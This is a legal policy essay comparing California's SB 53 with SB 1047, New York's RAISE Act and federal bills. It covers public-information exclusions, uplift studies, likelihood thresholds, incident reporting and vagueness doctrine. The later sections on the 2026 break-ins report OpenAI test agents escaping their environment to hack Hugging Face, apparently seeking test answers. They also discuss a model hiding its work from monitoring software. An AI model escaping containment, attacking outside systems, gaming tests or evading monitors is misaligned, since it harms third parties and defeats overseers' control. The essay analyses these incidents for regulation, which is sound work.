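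SB 1047 excluded information that was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person". *My takes on SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, took this to mean that harm didn't count if the model had only provided public information. A reply corrected this, because some public information is beyond an ordinary person's reach. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *Guide to SB 1047*, proposed exempting anything that a human expert could obtain, perhaps only for cyberattacks. For weapons, that would exempt nearly all the help that worries people. A professional chemist could have corrected the group's two errors, but the group had no chemist and got that help from the model.

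*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) instead excludes information available "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, regardless of who could find that source.

That difference is important when a model gathers scattered facts. Suppose a working method has nine steps, each published in a different paper. The model finds the steps, puts them in order and resolves two contradictions. Under SB 1047, the developer could have argued that the information was accessible because an ordinary person can read all nine papers. The state would have replied that an ordinary person wouldn't know which nine to read.

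Under SB 53 the state has the better argument. The model produced an ordered method, and no source published one. The developer could argue that the nine papers together are "a source", because California has a rule that singular words include the plural. But the papers together don't have a form similar to a set of working instructions. If they did, the law would exclude almost anything a model could say, because models learn from public text.

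A similar dispute reached federal court in 1979, when the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The writer, Howard Morland, had assembled it mostly from public sources and interviews. Judge Robert Warren blocked publication. He accepted that much of the information was public, but found that the article included concepts that were not public and could help a medium-sized country build a bomb faster. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed a letter containing much the same information.

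That case points to a weakness in SB 53's exclusion. If the group posted the model's corrected method on an online forum, a later attacker could get it there as well as from the model. The developer could then argue that the exclusion covers the later risk because the forum isn't a foundation model, even though a foundation model wrote the text. A court could answer that the information isn't "otherwise" accessible if it originally came from the model, but the statute doesn't settle this.

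The group's two corrections are harder to classify than the nine papers. If a standard handbook has the right method and the model merely quoted it, the exclusion probably applies. If the model read the group's description, worked out why their attempts were failing and told them what to change, the exclusion is harder to apply, because no handbook contains that diagnosis. The conversation would show which happened.

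Because the first RAISE Act had no such exclusion, a developer whose model repeated an encyclopedia entry would have had to argue that the output didn't materially enable the attack or wasn't a substantial factor in it.

### Harm in combination with other software

SB 53 also excludes harm that a frontier model causes "in combination with other software" if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". This exclusion adds little, because the definition already requires a material contribution. It mainly clarifies that harm doesn't count merely because the model was part of the same system as a dangerous tool.

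If the group uses a specialized program to design the toxin, and a frontier model only formats the program's output as a table, the exclusion applies because the program did the dangerous work. If the model instead selected the program's inputs, identified promising designs and explained how to make them, it contributed materially and the exclusion doesn't apply.

SB 1047 instead excluded harm if the model did not materially contribute to the *other software's ability* to cause or materially enable it. In the second case, the developer could have argued that the design program was as capable as before and the model had merely operated it well. The state would have replied that a program nobody in the group could operate had no practical ability to do harm until the model ran it. SB 53's wording avoids this dispute, which will matter more as people use models more often to run other programs.

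### What uplift studies can prove

Uplift is the ability a person gains from a model beyond what other sources would give. Researchers usually measure it with a randomized trial. They give one group of volunteers internet access and another group internet access and a model. Both groups do the same harmless task, which resembles part of making a weapon, and the researchers compare the results.

OpenAI ran an early trial of this kind, published in January 2024. It gave 100 people, half biologists with doctorates and half students, tasks about creating and releasing a biological threat. Those who also had GPT-4 gave slightly more accurate answers, but the difference was less than one point on a ten-point scale and too small to rule out chance. Models have improved greatly since then, so the trial is better evidence about the method than about current risk.

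A trial can help to answer the but-for question. Suppose 10 of 100 volunteers succeed with the internet alone, and 30 of 100 succeed when they also have a model. About 10 of those 30 would presumably have succeeded anyway, so the model made the difference for the other 20:

(30 − 10) ÷ 30 ≈ 67%

If a real attacker resembled the volunteers and succeeded with the model's help, there would be about a two-thirds chance that he needed it. If 20 of 100 had succeeded without the model, that chance would fall to 33 percent. The chance exceeds 50 percent when the model more than doubles the success rate, and courts have used the same threshold in cases about drugs and chemicals. In 1995 a federal appeals court applying California law required families to show that a morning-sickness drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects.

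A model that raised the success rate by half would be a serious danger, but by this calculation it would probably not be the but-for cause of any particular attack. The looser wording also suits these laws because a state trying to spot dangerous models needs to hear about attacks that a model made more likely, even if nobody can prove that the model was necessary.

The calculation depends on the attackers resembling the volunteers, and the six people in the example resemble them only loosely. One had laboratory experience, which suggests that the group needed the model less than typical volunteers would. But the group had also failed for a year, which suggests that it was stuck and needed the model more. A trial lasting a few days or weeks can't show which of those facts matters more. Volunteers also do stand-in tasks, perhaps with a different version of the model and with its safeguards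 switched on or off. An average from such a trial can't show whether this group would have found its two errors.

Direct evidence would usually be better. If the group's notes show a year of failures at the same two steps, followed by a change to both on the day after the conversation, a court would have little need for statistics. A developer that keeps logs may be able to find the conversation within its 15 days, which would be too little time to run a trial. If the group had run a freely downloadable model on its own computer, the only record of the conversation might be on a laptop that the police hold.

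SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care that critical harms could be "accurately and reliably attributed" to their models. The newer laws have no such duty, although nobody will report a model's contribution if it can't be traced. Uplift trials are much better suited to the assessments that developers make before release, which estimate what a model would add for many possible attackers. An average across many people is the right kind of evidence for that estimate.

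## Foreseeable and material risk: how likely the harm must be

No American frontier AI law sets a number for how likely a harm must be, though an uplift trial can help a developer estimate how much its model raises the chance of an attack. The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion concern how bad the harm would be. SB 53, and the New York and Illinois laws that share its definition, address likelihood only with the words "foreseeable and material", which none of the three laws defines.

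Suppose a safety team finds two risks in a model that its company is about to release. There is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the model will help someone spread a pathogen that kills 10,000 people. There is also a 50 percent chance that it will help someone release a toxic agent that kills exactly 40 people and injures nobody else. Multiplying each death toll by its probability gives the expected number of deaths:

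- Pathogen: 10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1
- Toxic agent: 40 × 1/2 = 20

The toxic agent would kill 20 times as many people on average, but only the pathogen passes the casualty threshold. SB 53 would let the company leave the toxic agent out of its risk assessments.

There is a reasonable argument for this. Ordinary lawsuits already give a company some reason to prevent 40 deaths, because it could afford to compensate the families. At $10 million per death, that would cost $400 million, which is less than the annual revenue of any large frontier developer. Compensation for the pathogen's victims would cost $100 billion, and a company that can't pay that much has less to fear from a lawsuit than it should. The argument is weaker if courts are reluctant to hold developers liable for an attacker's crime.

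The example also depends on an estimate far more exact than any safety team could make. If the toxic agent might kill anywhere from 20 to 60 people, with every number equally likely, the expected number of deaths is still 20, but the risk now passes the threshold:

| Risk | Expected deaths | Chance of more than 50 victims |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 chance of 10,000 deaths | 1 | 0.01% |
| 50% chance of exactly 40 deaths | 20 | None |
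| 50% chance of 20 to 60 deaths | 20 | About 12% |

A team that reports only its best guess of 40 deaths would therefore miss a risk that a more careful team would have to assess. Attacks that kill 40 people usually injure others too, so the third row is more realistic than the second.

### "Foreseeable" in tort law and "material" in securities law

California tort cases set a low bar for foreseeability. In *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone* (1983), a car left the road and hit a man in a phone booth near a busy street. He saw it coming but couldn't get out because the door jammed. The state's supreme court let him take the phone company to trial. It held that an event is foreseeable if it is likely enough that a reasonably thoughtful person would take it into account. The event doesn't have to be more probable than not.

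A 1 in 10,000 chance of harm could count as a foreseeable and material risk if the harm were severe enough. Aircraft designers and nuclear engineers routinely plan for events much rarer than that.

"Material" is a familiar term in securities law, which bars companies from misleading investors about material facts. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the leading case on uncertain events, a company had denied that it was discussing a merger. The U.S. Supreme Court held that whether the talks were material depended on both the probability of a merger and its importance to the company. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), a company that sold a cold remedy argued that reports of users losing their sense of smell couldn't be material unless they were statistically significant. The Court refused to replace this kind of judgment with a statistical cutoff.

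If a court borrowed the balancing test from *Basic*, the probability needed for a "material" risk would fall as the possible death toll rose. If the court decided that one expected death was enough, a risk of 51 deaths would be material at a probability of about 2 percent, and a risk of 10,000 deaths at 0.01 percent. SB 53 sets no threshold for expected deaths, so the court would have to choose one.

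A developer could reply that the definition's thresholds already account for the size of the harm, so "material" concerns only its probability. On that reading, a court might treat a 1 in 10,000 chance as too small to be material whatever the death toll. The balancing test seems better, because the developer's reading would let a company disregard a 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths, which is the kind of risk that the Act's supporters worried about.

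The definition also doesn't specify a time period. If the chance of a disaster is 1 in 10,000 each month and the model stays in use for three years, the total chance is about 1 in 280. Two companies could accurately report the same risk using these two different figures.

Some regulators do put numbers on probability. The Bureau of Reclamation, a federal agency that runs many large dams in the western United States, sees a stronger case for reducing a dam's risk once expected deaths exceed 0.001 a year. But the bureau's engineers can draw on decades of flood records and inspections, and nobody has comparable records of attacks carried out with AI. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies use probability estimates to help set capability thresholds, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a weapon, and then base major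 decisions mainly on those capabilities, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. SB 53 leaves developers to do something similar.

### Whose foresight, and when

SB 53 doesn't specify who must be able to foresee a "foreseeable" risk. It could be the developer's own staff, a reasonable developer or the general public. In tort cases, courts usually consider what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen, and they expect more from specialists. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held asbestos manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field.

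An expert standard also makes sense because, if only the developer's actual expectations counted, a company could reduce its duties by doing less research on what its model might do. Under an expert standard, a danger that competitors had published papers about would still be a foreseeable risk, even if the company ignored it.

The date for judging whether a risk is foreseeable is clear for a risk assessment, because the developer can use only what experts know at the time. It is less clear for an incident report, which the developer writes after something has gone wrong. The risk presumably has to be foreseeable before the incident, but reviewers already know what happened, which tends to make the incident look more predictable than it was.

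Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski measured hindsight bias in a 1995 experiment about a city that could have paid someone to watch a bridge for flood danger. Of the people who judged the decision in advance, 24 percent thought the city should pay. Of those told that a flood had followed, 57 percent found the city negligent for not paying.

Whether a harm seems foreseeable depends heavily on how the event is described, as the dispute over the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, shows. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. His complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Branch (2026) had also called it foreseeable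 within weeks of the attack, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*. Hugging Face's chief executive, however, called it "very weird and unprecedented" in an interview quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

All of them could be right. Experts had long expected capable models to attack outside systems, and Bonta noted that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Fewer people would have predicted that agents taking a hacking test would break into another company, apparently to look for the answers. In tort law, the broad kind of harm generally has to be foreseeable, but not the details, which favors Bonta. His claims are for public nuisance and unfair competition, though, so the case may never produce a ruling on what "foreseeable" means in SB 53.

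Hindsight is more useful in deciding whether a risk was *material*. Suppose a developer had put the chance of a certain disaster at one in a million, while an outside evaluator had put it at one in 100. A judge who knew both teams would have thought the developer 99 times as likely to be right. Then the disaster happens. The new odds are the old ones multiplied by the probability that each team gave the event:

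99 × 0.000001 : 1 × 0.01 ≈ 1 : 100

The evaluator is now about 100 times as likely to have been right, so the disaster is good evidence that the risk had been large all along. It is much weaker evidence that the developer could have known this beforehand. A company might therefore reasonably argue that a risk was material but not foreseeable.

### The harm levels that developers set for themselves

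Under the text of SB 53 in AGORA, a large developer must publish a framework describing the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The developer chooses those thresholds. According to the September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and requires developers only to explain "whether and how" they manage the risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that a company could comply by announcing that it does essentially nothing because it doesn't consider the risks important.

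According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July 2025 draft would have required a developer that released a model despite a catastrophic risk to publish its reasons. The enacted law requires only summaries of the company's assessments and of the other steps it took under its framework.

Several developers had published safety frameworks before SB 53 took effect, and some defined the harms they were trying to prevent at a much larger scale than the law did. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework defined "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, used similar figures as examples. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework referred to harm at "severe scale" without giving a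 number. Meta's 2025 framework described scenarios, such as a model breaking into a well-defended corporate network by itself. xAI's August 2025 framework came closest to the law, focusing on events that could kill more than 100 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

| Text | People | Money | Words about likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | "Foreseeable and material" |
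| OpenAI (April 2025) | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | "Plausible" |
| Anthropic (2023) | Thousands dead, as an example | Hundreds of billions, as an example | None in the definition |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | No figure | No figure | "Additional expected harm" |
| xAI (August 2025) | More than 100 dead | More than $1 billion | "Foreseeable and non-trivial" |

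Companies revise these documents often, so the table covers just the versions it names. Only Google DeepMind's wording clearly combines the likelihood of harm with its size, because it refers to "expected" harm, the quantity calculated at the start of this section. The toxic agent could therefore count as the more serious risk under Google DeepMind's approach.

If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, OpenAI's figures are at least 40 times SB 53's casualty threshold and 200 times its damage threshold. The difference may matter little in practice for biological weapons. A model that can teach a novice to grow and release a dangerous pathogen could contribute to 60 deaths or 60,000, and the company would test for the same skill either way.

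The difference matters much more for cyberattacks. The 2017 NotPetya attack did about $10 billion in damage, ten times California's threshold and far below OpenAI's. If a company looked only for models that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, it could conclude that a model capable of another NotPetya posed no severe risk.

A company that used its own, much higher figures to define catastrophic risk would have a problem under SB 53, because its framework has to address catastrophic risk as the Act defines it. If the company announced that its model posed "no catastrophic risk" based on those figures, it might also be making a misleading statement. The Act's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith would be easier to use if the company had published its definition next to the claim.

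The simplest solution is to write a separate document for the law. Anthropic did this in December 2025, when it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its older policy as a voluntary one. The company seems comfortable with the statutory figures. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the federal bill Anthropic drafted also uses more than 50 people and more than $1 billion, though as conditions for blocking a model rather than assessing one.

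### What counts as a critical safety incident

A developer that never estimates a probability may still have to report an incident. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, and the legislature raised the bar for three of the four between July and September 2025:

| Kind of incident | July 2025 draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gets into, changes or steals a model's weights | Reportable even if nobody was harmed | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
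| A catastrophic risk materializes | Harm results | Harm results |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death, bodily injury or damage to "rights in money or property" | Only death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this | Reportable without further conditions | Only if it shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

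As a result, a developer doesn't have to report the theft of its most powerful model's weights unless somebody gets hurt. The loss may run to billions of dollars, but it wouldn't count as a catastrophic risk materializing either, because people stole the weights and the model did nothing on the Act's list of conduct.

SB 53's 24-hour rule for emergencies covers only critical safety incidents, and a theft of model weights that hasn't hurt anyone yet isn't one. If a company learns that terrorists have stolen its weights and plan to use them next week, the law doesn't require it to call the police, though any sensible company would.

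The whistleblower provisions in section 1107 of the California Labor Code use a wider definition, which covers stolen weights if the theft causes death, bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property. That definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but it doesn't require the company to report the theft.

Most reports under California's law would involve physical harm, but a theft of more than $1 billion by an unsupervised model could qualify without any, and deception can qualify without causing harm of any kind. News coverage has sometimes described the reporting duty too narrowly. ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law*, for example, says that the law requires reports only of physical harm.

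The catastrophic category is the hardest to interpret. It covers "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", without repeating the figures. Suppose the man with the toxic agent releases it in a crowded underground station, where it could easily have killed 300 people, but ventilation fans carry most of it away and three people die.

On the narrow reading, the developer has nothing to report. A catastrophic risk is a risk that more than 50 people will die or suffer serious injury, so it materializes only when that happens. The structure of the section supports this reading, because two other kinds of incident expressly require only one death or bodily injury, and the legislature could have set a similarly low threshold here.

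On the broad reading, it is enough that the danger was catastrophic and some harm resulted from it. The Act attaches no number to the word "harm", courts must read the Act liberally, and the legislature's findings describe incident reports as a way to alert officials to "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". On this reading, officials should hear about a near miss in an underground station.

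The narrow reading is probably correct, because people don't usually say that a risk of mass casualties has materialized when there were no mass casualties. But that reading is bad for a reporting system, and a careful developer would report the three deaths anyway. The developer has little reason not to, since the law keeps reports confidential and doesn't treat them as admissions of a violation.

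The deception category raises the separate question of what baseline the increase in risk is measured from. Suppose a company puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, then raises its estimate to 3 in 10,000 because its model hides part of its work from the software that monitors it. The estimate has tripled, but it has risen by only 0.02 percentage points.

A court could treat either figure as the relevant one. It could also find that the company's starting estimate was too high or too low. A company that had already rated its model as very dangerous would learn less from the same deception, so it might have a better argument for not reporting than a company that had thought its model was safe.

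### The 2026 break-ins

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments, reached the internet and attacked other organizations' systems. The attack on Hugging Face is the best documented. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the agents were taking a test of their ability to find and exploit software flaws. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions between July 9 and 13. The agents were active inside the company's systems for roughly two and a half days.

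The known damage was small. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests, and it reported no effect on its other public models, datasets or packages. Branch, citing Reuters, adds that an OpenAI agent compromised a customer of a second company, Modal.

California's complaint describes a wider pattern, including incidents involving the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. It says OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but told investigators about more than 80. International Business Times UK notes that this doesn't mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. Baker Botts concluded in early November that none of the incidents disclosed by the leading labs had caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

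Assuming at least one of the models was over the compute threshold, the Hugging Face attack is a useful test of SB 53's four categories. OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents, but nobody died or was injured, so the loss-of-control category doesn't apply. No public account suggests that stolen weights hurt anyone. The attack cost Hugging Face far less than $1 billion to investigate and repair, so on the narrow reading the catastrophic category doesn't apply either.

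Even the broad reading probably wouldn't help an attorney general, who would have to show that the agents could have done more than $1 billion in damage in this incident. She could point out that many AI developers depend on Hugging Face, so malicious files placed there might have spread to thousands of companies. OpenAI would answer that the agents appeared to be looking for the test's answers and took little else.

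Deception is the closest fit of the four. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, but the Act requires "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer", and breaking out through a software flaw is more like picking a lock than lying to a guard. Altering records or disguising traffic to evade OpenAI's monitoring would have been much closer to deception. The exclusion for tests wouldn't obviously protect OpenAI, because the test was designed to measure hacking, not whether agents would deceive the company.

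The attorney general would also need to show a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", which would help her case. The company could reply that it already knew its models were good at hacking and had taken this into account when assessing the risk.

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would probably have covered the same attack, because loss of control then counted if it damaged someone's property. New York's first RAISE Act required developers to report a model acting autonomously other than at a user's request, or a critical failure of the developer's controls, if either gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* concludes that the EU's rules for AI systems would not require a report of the attack, because they seem to count only physical objects as property.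 It adds that the European Commission has recognized this mismatch in its separate guidelines for AI models.

| Text | Would the developer have had to report Hugging Face? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Probably | Damage to property was enough |
| SB 53 as enacted | Only if the agents deceived OpenAI and this showed materially increased risk | Nobody was hurt |
| RAISE as first signed | Probably, if the attack showed an increased risk of critical harm | No actual harm required |
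| EU rules for AI systems | Apparently not | No physical damage |

New York's and Illinois's current laws were not yet in force in July, but they wouldn't have changed the answer much. KPMG, comparing the three states' rules, describes one definition of a critical safety incident for all of them.

Governor Newsom seems to have concluded that the definition was too narrow. His executive order of September 18, 2026 asked for recommendations on updating it to include "loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack" (Random Lengths News, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”*, 2026). CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the existing law as setting "a high bar" and reports that advocates of tighter regulation want it lowered. The order doesn't bind courts' interpretation of SB 53, but it would make it awkward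 for the state to argue later that the law had clearly covered the attack.

The recommendations, released on November 18, would expand incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's announcement. CalMatters reports that the panel also wants to cut the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. The legislature would have to pass both changes.

The difficult part will be deciding how minor an incident a rule should cover. According to the complaint, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment on September 20 and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI noticed within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours. A rule covering every escape would include this incident, while a rule limited to unauthorized access to someone else's computers might not.

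A broad rule seems manageable. Reporting all of OpenAI's roughly 80 incidents would have been a modest amount of paperwork for a company of its size, and the state would have known about the pattern much earlier. A short form for minor escapes and a full report for attacks on outsiders would keep the important cases from getting lost. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* lists how to sort incident information among the choices California faces in carrying out SB 53.

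### What the state has published

The public can't use a records request to find out whether OpenAI reported the attack under SB 53, because the Act exempts incident reports from California's public records law. Starting January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) must send the legislature and the governor an annual, anonymized summary of the incidents it has reviewed.

No such report appears to have come out by early December 2026, which is unsurprising given the date. As of August, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page had instructions for developers and members of the public to file reports through an online portal, and it listed no incidents.

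The filings should eventually show how companies understand the definition, since each report must state why the incident qualifies. The annual summary may reveal much less. It could convey the most useful information without naming anyone by counting the reports in each of the four categories and giving the number of people hurt in each incident. For example, if a developer had reported three deaths as the materialization of a catastrophic risk, the legislature would learn that at least one company had adopted the broad reading.

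## How far the numbers limit officials and courts

The argument that the figures cure vagueness has four steps:

1. SB 1047 was vague because nobody could tell how many victims made "mass casualties".
2. "More than 50 people" has only one meaning.
3. A developer can therefore tell in advance which harms the law covers.
4. An attorney general therefore can't stretch the law to punish a company she dislikes.

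SB 1047's lack of a figure for "mass casualties" was a gap, but the bill also depended on whether a risk was "unreasonable" and, in its catch-all, on whether a harm was of "comparable severity". A casualty figure would not have defined either of those phrases.

The number 50 has only one meaning, but the same outbreak can come to 50 victims or 65 depending on how a court reads "serious injury". In *Coates v. Cincinnati* (1971), the Supreme Court struck down a city ordinance that also combined a clear number with an unclear phrase. The ordinance made it a crime for "three or more persons" to gather on a sidewalk and behave in a way that was "annoying" to passers-by. The Court objected to the word "annoying" because different things annoy different people.

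*Coates* doesn't mean a court would strike down SB 53. "Material" is a much more familiar legal word than "annoying", and the Cincinnati ordinance restricted the right to assemble, which courts protect closely. But a definition can still be vague even if it includes an exact number.

Some duties make it easier than others for a developer to tell in advance what the law covers. Incident reports are mostly based on the number of actual victims, while risk assessments require developers to predict that number. Since 2015, the Supreme Court has struck down three laws that depended on estimates of risk.

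### Three cases about estimating risk

Samuel Johnson pleaded guilty in Minnesota to possessing a gun as a convicted felon. Federal law set a minimum sentence of 15 years if he had three earlier convictions for a "violent felony", which included any crime involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". One of his earlier crimes was possessing a short-barreled shotgun. Judges had to imagine the ordinary case of that crime and decide whether it was risky enough, without considering what he had done with the shotgun.

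In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a clause lengthening prison sentences for people with past crimes that presented a "serious potential risk of physical injury" was too vague. Justice Scalia's opinion said the law didn't establish how to estimate the risk or how much risk was enough. He asked whether a judge should use statistics, a survey, expert evidence, Google or gut instinct to decide what the ordinary case of a crime involves. In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), the Court found the same two flaws in a law that let the government deport noncitizens for crimes involving a "substantial risk" of physical force. In *United States v. Davis* (2019), it struck down a similar clause in a law that added prison time for using a gun in a violent crime.

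SB 53 leaves partly open how a developer should estimate the chance that a stranger will use its model in an attack, and how large that chance must be to count as "material." The casualty figure doesn't help with either question. If the law in *Johnson* had required a risk of injury to more than 50 people, judges would still have had to imagine an ordinary case and decide how much risk was too much.

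The same opinion also helps SB 53. The government had warned that the ruling would cast doubt on dozens of other laws that used phrases like "substantial risk". Scalia replied that he didn't doubt those laws in general, because they apply to what somebody actually did, whereas the sentencing law applied to an imagined crime. A developer's risk assessment is somewhere between the two, because the company can test a real model but the attackers are hypothetical.

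SB 53's penalties also depend very little on those predictions. A large developer chooses its own risk assessment method and thresholds in its published framework, so it answers both questions from *Johnson* itself. The attorney general can then check whether it followed the framework. The Act excuses a developer's false statement about its risks if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. It has no such exception for failing to report an incident, but most reports concern events that have already happened.

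SB 53's duty to report a model that deceives its developer is the exception. It applies only if the deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", so the developer has to estimate the risk before and after and decide whether the difference is big enough. The duty can apply even if nobody has died, so there may be no deaths to count. The law doesn't protect a company that gets this wrong in good faith. If a court ever found part of SB 53 too vague to enforce, it would most likely be this duty.

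### The looser test for businesses

In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an ordinance that gave shopkeepers no number for deciding which pipes it covered. The Illinois village required businesses to get a license and keep certain records if they sold items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". Flipside, a store in the village, sold pipes and rolling papers along with music and novelties.

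The Court gave several reasons for tolerating more vagueness in laws that regulate business. Companies can read a law and plan for it, and they can often ask officials what it means. Civil penalties do less damage than criminal ones when a law is unclear. Requiring that the violator acted knowingly also protects people who made an honest mistake. The Court said it would be stricter with a law that threatened free speech.

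Most of this favors SB 53. The law mainly concerns a few companies with large legal departments, some of which followed the bill closely. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced its support on September 8, 2025, three days after the definition reached its final form. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue.

Asking officials what "single incident" means is harder in California, where no agency can make rules defining the term. New York's office can make such rules, so New York's version of the same definition is easier to defend.

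Courts may apply a strict vagueness test even when a penalty is civil. In *Dimaya*, the government argued for a looser test because deportation is a civil penalty, but four justices refused because deportation is so severe. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who provided the fifth vote, doubted that civil laws in general deserved a looser test, since some civil penalties are harsher than criminal ones. A $1 million fine is not severe for a company of this size, but the argument for a strict test would be stronger against a law that let an official shut down the company's main product.

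The most promising challenge to SB 53 is on free speech grounds, because the law compels companies to publish documents and restricts what they say about catastrophic risk. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that parts of a California law probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. SB 53 requires less contested information, and states can ban misleading commercial claims. Still, a company could argue that its estimate of an extreme risk is a scientific opinion, and that a court should therefore read "material" more strictly.

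A vagueness challenge to SB 53 as a whole would very probably fail. It would probably fail even if the Act had no casualty figure, since the ordinance in Hoffman Estates survived such a challenge without a numerical threshold.

### The same definition under SB 1047

Suppose that legislators had swapped the two casualty phrases, so that SB 1047 used "more than 50 people" and SB 53 used "mass casualties".

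SB 1047 would have remained difficult to apply. A company that saw a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster with more than 50 victims would still have had to decide whether that was an "unreasonable risk". If it wrongly decided that the risk was reasonable, it would have broken the law by releasing the model. The definition of critical harm determined what the duty of care covered, so any uncertainty in that definition would have left the company unsure whether it could sell its product.

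SB 53 would mostly have worked without a casualty number. Each large developer would have had to explain in its framework what it meant by mass casualties, and the state would have held it to that definition. Incident reporting would have worked less well, because a company and the attorney general could disagree in good faith about whether 30 victims counted as mass casualties.

California reduced its officials' discretion mainly by changing the duty, and the number made a smaller difference. SB 1047 would have left the attorney general a great deal of discretion, but a court would probably still have found it clear enough to be constitutional. Scalia's opinion accepted laws that apply a standard of risk to real conduct, and the bill covered well-advised companies that could have pointed to common industry practice.

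### Who can change the figures

An official who can change a threshold doesn't need to interpret it loosely. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the compute threshold by regulation, but not the $100 million cost condition. An early version of SB 53 gave the Attorney General a similar power over coverage, but that power was removed. Only the legislature can now change California's figures, after hearing from the Department of Technology.

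New York's office has the widest power of the three states, but it probably can't change the 50-person figure, since a regulation can't contradict the statute it implements. It could fill a gap in the statute by defining "serious injury" as admission to hospital. A rule requiring reports of escapes in which nobody was hurt would be harder to defend. In 2014 New York's highest court threw out New York City's ban on selling sugary drinks in containers larger than 16 ounces. The Board of Health had chosen the limit itself, and the court held that trading off health, commerce and personal choice was up to elected legislators.

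Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a federal bill that would require testing of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but the change would need a joint resolution of Congress, which is about as hard to pass as a new law.

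The other is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in the U.S. House in July. It would let a Commerce Department official raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. A change would take effect at least 180 days after publication.

| Text | Compute threshold | Revenue, cost or spending conditions | Casualty and damage figures |
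|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | State agency could raise or lower it | Legislature, apart from inflation | Legislature, apart from inflation |
| SB 53 | Legislature | Legislature | Legislature |
| RAISE as amended, Illinois SB 315 | Legislature | Legislature | Legislature |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce official could raise it | Commerce official could raise them | Congress |

An official who can only raise the threshold couldn't use that power to bring in a company that had criticized the administration. She could still use it to let a friendly company out, but she would have to exempt every other company of the same size too. However, the bill requires her to consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency", and better algorithms let a developer build an equally dangerous model with less computing. That would often be a reason to lower the threshold, which she couldn't do.

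### An attorney general with other laws to use

California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows that the casualty and damage thresholds do little to restrain an attorney general who can sue without relying on SB 53. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, but Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation, served a subpoena around the start of October and sued on November 16.

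International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims. One is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. The other is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning it harms a community or a considerable number of people. Neither claim requires a minimum number of victims or amount of damage.

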